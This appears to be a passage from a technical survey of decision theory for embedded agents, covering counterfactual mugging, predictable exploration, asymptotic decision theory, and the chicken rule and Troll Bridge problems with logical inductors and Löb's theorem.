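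Garrabrant's second obstacle shows that a better predictor is not always enough. It is a version of a decision problem called counterfactual mugging. Each day has a random bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns the bit before it acts. The predictor uses a second, much more powerful logical inductor, Q, which receives the bits only long afterwards but can tell exactly what the agent would do if it were given either value. The utility is

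Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000

The agent gets a large reward if the bit is 1 and Q predicts that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0, but it gets no such reward if the bit is 0.

Garrabrant first considers what would happen if the agent did not know the bit either. The predictor foresees exploration, so exploring by taking the 5 brings the reward half the time and yields 0.055 on average, compared with 0.010 for taking the 10. The agent should therefore converge to taking the 5. Garrabrant writes that it converges to the 10, but this is apparently a slip, since he has just written that exploring into the 5 "is rewarded" and exploring into the 10 "is punished".

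Once the agent knows the bit, it goes back to taking the 10. If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer affect. If the bit is 0, the prediction has no effect on its utility. The table gives the utility of each policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each value of the bit, ignoring exploration steps.

| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
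|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the 5 on 0 and the 10 on 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the 10 on 0 and the 5 on 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The agent ends up with the first policy, although the third is worth almost six times as much. Exploration cannot correct this, because when the bit is 0 the agent sees only the 0.005 it loses by taking the 5. The benefit arises only on days when the bit is 1.

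Garrabrant argues that cases like this contrived-looking example come up constantly, as in poker or whenever people keep secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still decline to answer a question, so that declining gives nothing away when they do have a secret. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob minimizes his own losses by answering honestly. If Alice has a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, Alice would want to commit to never showing her card, but once she has a low one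 she is tempted to show it.

An agent that would want to bind its later self in this way would prefer to run a different decision theory, and Garrabrant regards that preference as a bad sign for any theory. Updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by choosing whatever policy would have looked best before the observation. This requires earlier beliefs that already cover every situation the agent might meet. A Bayesian agent has such beliefs in its prior, but a logical inductor's beliefs do not come from updating a prior, so the agent has nothing equivalent to go back to. Garrabrant reports that universal inductors, an attempt to supply an equivalent, did not work for this purpose.

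### Exploring predictably

In *Predictable Exploration* (2017), Demski tries to change the exploration instead of the predictor. If an agent explored in a way that others could predict, for example by using a very predictable pseudorandom source, it would learn what happens when it reliably takes an action. Demski sees two difficulties. First, the agent's own inductor could also predict the exploration, so its expectations would again be unreliable for actions it was not about to take. Second, in games, an opponent that can see the agent is about to cooperate may defect, so predictable exploration would teach the agent to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Predictable single actions also provide no information about games in which the best strategy is to randomise.

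Demski proposes exploring over policies to address the difficulty with games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy can be a rule that sets the agent's probability of cooperating according to its prediction of the other player. The policy "NicerBot" predicts the other player's probability of cooperating, then cooperates with a probability higher by a small ε. With the payoffs above, a player who cooperates with probability q against an accurate NicerBot expects 1 + q + 2ε, as long as q + ε is at most 1, so cooperating more raises that player's expected payoff. The extra ε makes NicerBot slightly exploitable, but it also lets two NicerBots reach full cooperation, since each tries to cooperate slightly more than the other. Two players who only matched each other's probabilities could remain at mutual defection. An agent that sometimes explored by visibly following NicerBot would find that others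 cooperated on those occasions, and could then adopt the policy for ordinary rounds.

Whether an unpredictable action has different consequences from a habitual one depends on the other players. Demski notes that LIDT agents defect against NicerBot because they treat predictions of their own behaviour as fixed, and NicerBot responds only to its prediction. A very shrewd player might also defect against NicerBot, holding out for a policy that cooperates with a much higher probability than the player itself does. Such a player would sacrifice some utility now to teach the agent which policies to use.

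Demski offers a "somewhat unprincipled" solution to the difficulty with foreseeable exploration. On day n, the agent chooses a policy using the market from an earlier day, such as n/2 or log n, and explores by the usual rule. The earlier market cannot predict the exploration, so its estimates remain sound. Other agents that have computed for the full n days can work out which policy the agent chose, and so predict the exploration. The agent then runs the market up to day n and applies the chosen policy to the later, better-informed prices.

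In Garrabrant's Newcomb-like case, the day-n market could then predict an exploratory choice of the 5 and price it near 1, so the agent would get a utility of about 0.105 and learn to take the 5. The method can also handle counterfactual mugging if the earlier market runs before the agent learns the bit. The market can then compare the four policies in the table by their averages and choose the third. In a comment on the post, Demski expected the method to solve this and other problems that require some updatelessness, but not to provide the full stability under self-modification that researchers want from an updateless theory.

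The method leaves open how early the earlier market should be. The prices in a very early market are too inaccurate for the agent to choose well, while those in a late one may already reflect facts that the agent would have done better to ignore. Demski wants decisions made at the earliest stage where they can "be sensibly made", and says it is unclear what "sensible" should mean. Adding more stages, with the agent using each to choose how it will decide at the next, raises the same question about the first stage. The agent cannot use the later market to evaluate policies either, because by then the prices reflect which policy it chose and the others have a probability near 0. The agent also cannot use a market to evaluate every function from market prices to actions, so it would have to use a small set of policies that depend on a few key beliefs, and Demski has no rule for picking them.

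One commenter on the post described the chicken rule and exploration as ways of cutting every logical link between the agent's action and anything that might predict it. This helps in games where the agent wants to be unpredictable, but it also cuts the links that would let a partner in the prisoner's dilemma rely on the agent. On this view, an agent should choose which links to keep, and make that choice predictably. Demski agreed and suggested applying the chicken rule again to the choice of policy, but expected versions of the same problems to reappear at that level.

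The discussion under *Predictable Exploration* also covers whether an agent that searches for proofs could use the same device. Suppose a predictor with less computing time than the agent puts a million dollars in a box if it can prove that the agent will take only that box. An agent that stopped thinking early could reason that, if it took one box now, the predictor would find a short proof of this. But to decide when stopping early is worthwhile, the agent would need to reason at a moment early enough to prove that the predictor could still prove what the agent would do, and late enough to check that the predictor's limited reasoning was sound. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that such a moment exists. For an LIDT agent, a suitable moment is quite likely to exist, because a logical inductor can learn from experience to trust a more powerful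 reasoner without proving it sound.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, does not need exploration steps. An ADT agent has a finite list of hypotheses called embedders, each a function that gives the payoff for any strategy put in the agent's place. The agent first uses its logical inductor to estimate what each embedder gives for the agent's own algorithm, and sets the embedder aside if this differs noticeably from the utility the agent actually expects. From the remaining embedders, it picks the one whose best strategy has the highest predicted payoff, and plays that strategy. This tests the optimistic prediction, because if the actual payoff is lower, the embedder tends to be set aside in later rounds.

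In the Newcomb-like case, the correct embedder puts the strategy into both the action and the prediction. "Always take the 5" then yields 0.105 and "always take the 10" yields 0.010, so an agent that uses this embedder takes the 5. Because the agent compares habits, the payoff from a single action that the predictor didn't expect has no effect on its choice. ADT still fails in counterfactual mugging. One suggested remedy is to choose the strategy with little computation and then run it with much more. This resembles Demski's two stages and also leaves open how much less computation to use for the choice.

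The restriction to a finite list is a serious limitation. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock, and for every n the list contains an embedder in which the shocks stop after n presses and each later press gives a reward of 1. The evidence never refutes all of these embedders, so the agent keeps pressing. ADT also treats each choice separately, so it cannot plan a sequence of actions.

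The theory's original optimality proof wrongly assumed that if two strategies are equally good, an agent that mixes them does equally well. Suppose the agent has to make the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always going left and always going right both yield 1, but an even mixture yields only 0.5. A later post, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, proves that under certain conditions an ADT agent has sublinear regret, meaning its total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds. One condition is that the list includes a suitable embedder that passes the check against reality.

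### Agents that predict their own actions

A more recent theory keeps the evidential link between similar agents and defines expectations for untaken actions without relying on exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent's own behaviour. Such an agent learns about the world from its own actions as well as its observations. If it thinks another player may be a copy of itself, its choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

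These agents also face the division by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent's model must give every possible history and action a probability above 0. An agent that becomes certain of its behaviour in the limit loses this property. For that case they define a "conditional completion", which takes the missing expectations from a sequence of models that have the grain of uncertainty and converge to the agent's final beliefs. For example, suppose an agent playing against its copy gives probability 1 − ε to "we both cooperate" and ε to "we both defect", and ε shrinks to 0. The probability that the copy defects if the agent defects is ε/ε = 1 for every positive ε, so the limit is also 1. The agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

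The completion depends on which sequence one chooses. If the vanishing probability ε belonged to "I defect and my copy cooperates", the final beliefs would be the same certainty of mutual cooperation, but the agent would expect 3 from defecting. As in the five-and-ten problem, the value of the action not taken is 0/0 until the choice of sequence determines it. The agent's experience does little to restrict that choice when it also has to learn the rewards of its actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy look optimal and that the agents' observations never contradict. AIXI's unlucky prior, which rules out any departure from its habits, is a belief of this kind. They conclude that agents need robust exploration to correct such beliefs, and that the ordinary motive of gathering useful information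 is often too weak.

In a favourable case, though, these agents can learn to cooperate without ever having tried it. Meulemans and colleagues describe two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same range of deterministic policies. If α is below 1/2, both begin by defecting. Each round in which they act alike makes the copy hypothesis more likely, and they switch to permanent cooperation as soon as it is more likely than not. They eventually cooperate if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect forever against a player who always defects. With m = 0.1, for example, α has to be above 1/11.

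Adding random exploration to this example would undo the cooperation. If one agent defected by chance while the other cooperated, the two would have acted differently after the same history, which identical deterministic programs cannot do. Both agents would then rule out the copy hypothesis and lose their reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future research to adapt active exploration methods to such agents.

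## When exploring itself is punished: the chicken rule and the Troll Bridge problem

Exploration can also fail when no other player is trying to imitate or exploit the agent. Suppose the agent can work out that it would take some action only by exploring, and the environment punishes actions taken that way. The agent then concludes that the action is bad, although taking it for an ordinary reason would be safe. Fallenstein found such a case in the proof-based setting, where the chicken rule takes the place of exploration.

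### The odd counterfactuals of the chicken rule

Fallenstein's agent has two actions. Action 2 always yields the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields the worst. Since PA proves only true statements, any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, even if it does so without any reasoning. Fallenstein's agent, however, takes action 2.

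The agent has a halting oracle and judges each action by what PA proves would follow from it. This is equivalent to checking what holds in every model of PA in which the agent takes the action. A model is a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. Because PA cannot prove its own consistency, some models contain an object that, inside the model, meets the definition of a proof of a contradiction.

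To take action 1 on its merits, the agent would need a proof that action 1 yields the best outcome. PA could then deduce that the agent takes action 1, that no proof rules this out, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, and an inconsistent system proves everything, including that the agent does not take action 1. So in every model where the agent takes action 1, it is also "provable" that it does not, which means the chicken rule fired and the outcome is the worst one. The agent therefore takes action 2.

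Fallenstein's agent has no explicit chicken step. But it looks for proofs that an action leads to an outcome, starting with the best outcome, and acts on the first proof it finds. As in Benson-Tilsen's result, this search order has the same effect as the rule, so deleting the explicit step does not protect against Fallenstein's problem. This bears on Slepnev's comment that agents with a halting oracle can do without the chicken rule. Slepnev had made a similar comment on an earlier post, *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, and Demski replied that the agent described there still contains the rule implicitly.

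Any agent that relies on PA will do badly on some problems, but its failure on Fallenstein's problem is harder to detect. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and the agent has no sign that one of these results is misleading. If a problem instead rewarded action 1 when PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, PA would prove nothing about what either action yields, which would at least show that the agent is choosing in ignorance.

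Eisenstat gives a similar example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that this would yield 10, but PA instead proves that it would yield 0. The example refutes a conjecture by Garrabrant, which was roughly that when PA can prove two conflicting claims about an action, the one with a much shorter proof describes what would really happen. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* credits Fallenstein with pointing to another counterexample. Eisenstat attributes the problem to a step that infers the success of the agent's proof search from its action. The step is logically valid but "causally backwards", because the search causes the action.

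### From the chicken rule to random exploration

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) presents Eisenstat's example as a story. Demski credits the results to Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0. The dumb reason is exploration for a learning agent, and an inconsistency in the agent's own logic for a proof-searching one. Demski connects the two cases through a chain of four rules, each a small change from the one before.

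1. If you can prove that you will not take an action, take it. This is the chicken rule.
2. If you give an action probability 0, take it. For an agent that gives probability 0 to exactly the statements it can disprove, this is the chicken rule again.
3. If you give an action a probability below ε, take it. Garrabrant's exploration clauses have this form.
4. With probability ε, take the action at random. An outside source of randomness replaces the agent's predictions of itself.

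The chicken rule ensures that each action occurs in some model of the agent's beliefs, so the agent can reason about it logically. Exploration makes the agent try each action, so it can estimate the results from data.

### Why the agent refuses to cross

In the purely logical version of Troll Bridge, the agent's refusal to cross is understandable, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. Its certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed is odd, though. The same defense of the refusal doesn't apply to Demski's probabilistic version, because the agent there can take risks.

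This agent crosses if its probability of crossing, P(cross), is 0, and stays if its probability of staying is 0. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and it stays if the two are equal. Its probabilities are consistent with logic, so it gives probability 0 to anything that PA refutes. If the agent crosses because P(cross) was 0, the troll blows up the bridge.

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
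2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It crossed either because crossing had the higher expected utility or because P(cross) was 0. Given the proof in line 1, it cannot have expected more than −10 from crossing, and it expected 0 from staying. So P(cross) was 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
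6. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves, without any suppositions, that crossing yields −10.
7. The agent is certain of what PA proves. It expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it stays.

The size of the penalty matters only in line 3, which requires being blown up to be worse than staying. The agent would refuse to cross even if being blown up were worse by only a millionth of a unit. If it weighed the risk, it would cross with a penalty that small even if it had only one chance in a million of getting the 10. But the proof has made it certain of the explosion, so it does not weigh the risk.

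The agent's tie-breaking rule does not matter much either. If the agent crossed when the two expected utilities were equal, Demski would have the troll punish ties as well, and the proof would still work.

Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that line 3 assumes logical omniscience. PA may prove that crossing is bad even if the agent has not found the proof, and the agent might then still rate crossing higher. Demski holds that the agent only has to respect the proofs it can see, and to see this one eventually. That requires reading "PA proves" as "the agent's search finds a proof". The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not cover a search of limited length, so the argument for a realistic agent needs a version for bounded proofs and some care about proof lengths.

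### Whether the reasoning is a mistake

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent sounded sane in reasoning that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and therefore proved its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail.

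When the reader pressed the point, Demski conceded that a dumb-looking move can be good evidence that one's next moves will be dumb too. But this inference is circular if the move looks dumb only because poor moves are expected to follow it. Demski was willing to accept that the proof-searching agent might be reasoning sanely, because it can never prove that crossing is safe and so has an independent reason not to cross. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, and Demski considered its reasoning "completely wrong".

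Demski also compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent that treats its choice as evidence refuses to smoke, although refusing doesn't remove the lesion. In Troll Bridge, an inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, and the agent refuses to cross as if staying put could keep its logic consistent.

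### Adding exploration

One remedy is to make the agent cross occasionally so that it can see that the bridge holds. But in the version of the problem for exploring agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or when PA is inconsistent, since in either case the agent may be crossing for some reason other than that crossing is a good idea.

Demski considers an agent that plays repeatedly and explores with a small probability by tossing a coin. It otherwise follows the same rules as before, except that it breaks ties at random. Suppose PA proves that crossing on a certain round yields −10, and the agent crosses on that round anyway. It knew that staying was worth more, so it was either exploring or acting on the P(cross) = 0 clause. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, so by Löb's theorem, PA again proves that crossing is bad. From then on, the agent crosses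 only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time, so the data from exploration support the mistaken conclusion.

Demski claims that an LIDT agent with exploration steps may cross safely for a long time, get 10 on every ordinary crossing, and apparently learn that the bridge is safe, but then find the proof and stop crossing. Demski omits the argument for this case, so the claim rests partly on an earlier sketch in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017).

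That sketch concerns Demski's two-stage agent, which uses an early market to choose its policy. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying 5 and being blown up 0. Suppose that by the time of the early market there is a proof that crossing on day n yields 0. If n is large enough that the market's prices reflect such proofs, the agent will choose a policy of staying, so it can cross only by exploring, and it then gets 0. Löb's theorem completes the argument. Using an earlier market only postpones the failure, because its prices eventually reflect the proof as long as the time allowed for the first stage keeps growing. Demski had not checked the sketch in detail.

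### A market that can disbelieve a proof

In a comment on the 2017 post, Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth tried to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if the market's probabilities jump to 100% as soon as something is proved, a proof against crossing would eliminate the trader immediately. Demski expected the same result if the probabilities rose quickly but not instantly after a proof, but could see how that difference might block the argument.

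Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* examines the question with payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for being blown up, and concludes that an agent whose probabilities jump to 100% probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard algorithm appears to allow the same failure, because the budgeting flaw lets even a trader with little money place enormous bets on anything already proved. If a proof against crossing appeared, such a trader would overwhelm everyone betting the other way, and the agent would stay put. The existence of a proof would therefore guarantee that the agent acts on it, as line 5 of the argument requires.

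Appel's variant breaks this link by capping how many shares a trader can move at once, based on its budget and the least it could be worth in any plausible world. One wealthy trader, the "enforcer", then bets on crossing. It starts buying when the contracts that pay out if crossing succeeds fall below 51 cents, and it commits all its money by the time they reach 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, the agent expects more than 0.505 from crossing and about 0.5 from staying, so it crosses.

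The enforcer resembles the wealthy trader that kept the agent on the 5, except that its bets are tested and turn out well. If 1% of crossings are exploratory, a contract bought for 51 cents pays 99 cents on average. A proof that crossing is bad would not change the agent's choice, because no opponent could bet enough on it to outweigh the enforcer. Since the agent would disbelieve such a proof, Löb's theorem no longer produces one.

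Appel's argument requires that the enforcer's opponents, who lose money on average, never become as rich as the enforcer. "Gambler's ruin" results show that someone who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke, and Appel was "extremely confident" that a suitable version exists but did not prove it. In the simplest case, where bets settle at once on truly random events, a standard inequality is enough. It implies, for example, that a gambler who starts a losing game with 7 dollars and cannot borrow has at most a 7% chance of ever reaching 100. But the agent's exploration is only pseudorandom, and the results may reach the market late. The argument also assumes that news of explosions does not arrive systematically sooner than news of safe crossings.

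The capped market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that rapidly increases its bets on settled sentences can exploit it. Appel says it still has every property proved in *Logical Induction*, because the traders used in those proofs can all work within the cap. But Appel called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the right one to drop exploration steps entirely.

Demski objects to this kind of solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). An agent can cross the bridge if it gives some proved statements a probability slightly below 1, but correcting those probabilities would improve its beliefs by every ordinary standard while making its decisions much worse. Demski wants an agent that crosses while giving probability 1 to everything proved, or at least a principled reason for making an exception in this case.

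### Whether the problem is fair

Appel argues in *Musings on Exploration* that Troll Bridge is unfair because it punishes experimentation itself. One can adapt the troll to almost any method of balancing exploration against reward. The troll can blow up the bridge when the agent randomises or, if the agent adds a bonus to actions for the information they would provide, when the bonus for crossing is large. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens". Randomised experiments are one of the main ways to learn what causes what, so Appel thinks nobody should demand optimal behaviour where the environment sabotages them.

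Appel at first exempted Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration clause for the troll to detect. After a commenter pointed out that the method still randomises over beliefs, Appel accepted that a troll could target it by blowing up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

Demski agrees that a troll can fool an ordinary reinforcement learner by punishing exploration, but does not think this is the point of the problem. A learner that does no logical reasoning gets stuck only if it starts out pessimistic. If it initially expects crossing to go well, it crosses, gets the reward and keeps crossing. Every learner would fail if the troll also punished any crossing not justified by a record of successful crossings. But then no agent could build up such a record, so an agent that stayed put would be doing nothing wrong. In the real Troll Bridge, the agent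 refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, even though it could cross safely.

Appel's objection is therefore strongest against trolls that react to exploration steps. It is weaker against the probabilistic version without exploration, where the troll reacts only to the P(cross) = 0 clause. If the agent's logic is consistent, that clause is never triggered, so the troll never spoils an experiment. The agent doesn't cross because of a proof about what would happen if the clause were triggered.

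### Demski's dilemma

Every version of the problem relies on some form of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule brings back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common than anything like a troll. One commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thought that an agent might need the rule as a foundation and still be able to decide, for sensible reasons, not to use it in cases like Troll Bridge, but nobody has shown how.

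Demski proposes that the agent stop calculating the value of an action from conditional probabilities and use separate counterfactual expectations instead. Demski argues that these should agree with the conditional expectations in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept and be sure to lose on. But a proof that crossing yields −10 would not automatically lower the counterfactual expectation. Under the supposition in line 1, the agent could still expect 10 from crossing, so it could cross and get 10. Line 5 would then fail, the proof against crossing would not exist, and the two kinds of expectation would never differ in a real situation.

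Demski has not constructed such a theory, which would have to make the two expectations agree through learning without forcing them to agree in the hypothetical case. Agents that do rely on conditional expectations face what Demski calls a "catch-22". They need the chicken rule to block the spurious proof that stops them from taking the 10, but the same rule allows the proof that stops them from crossing the bridge.
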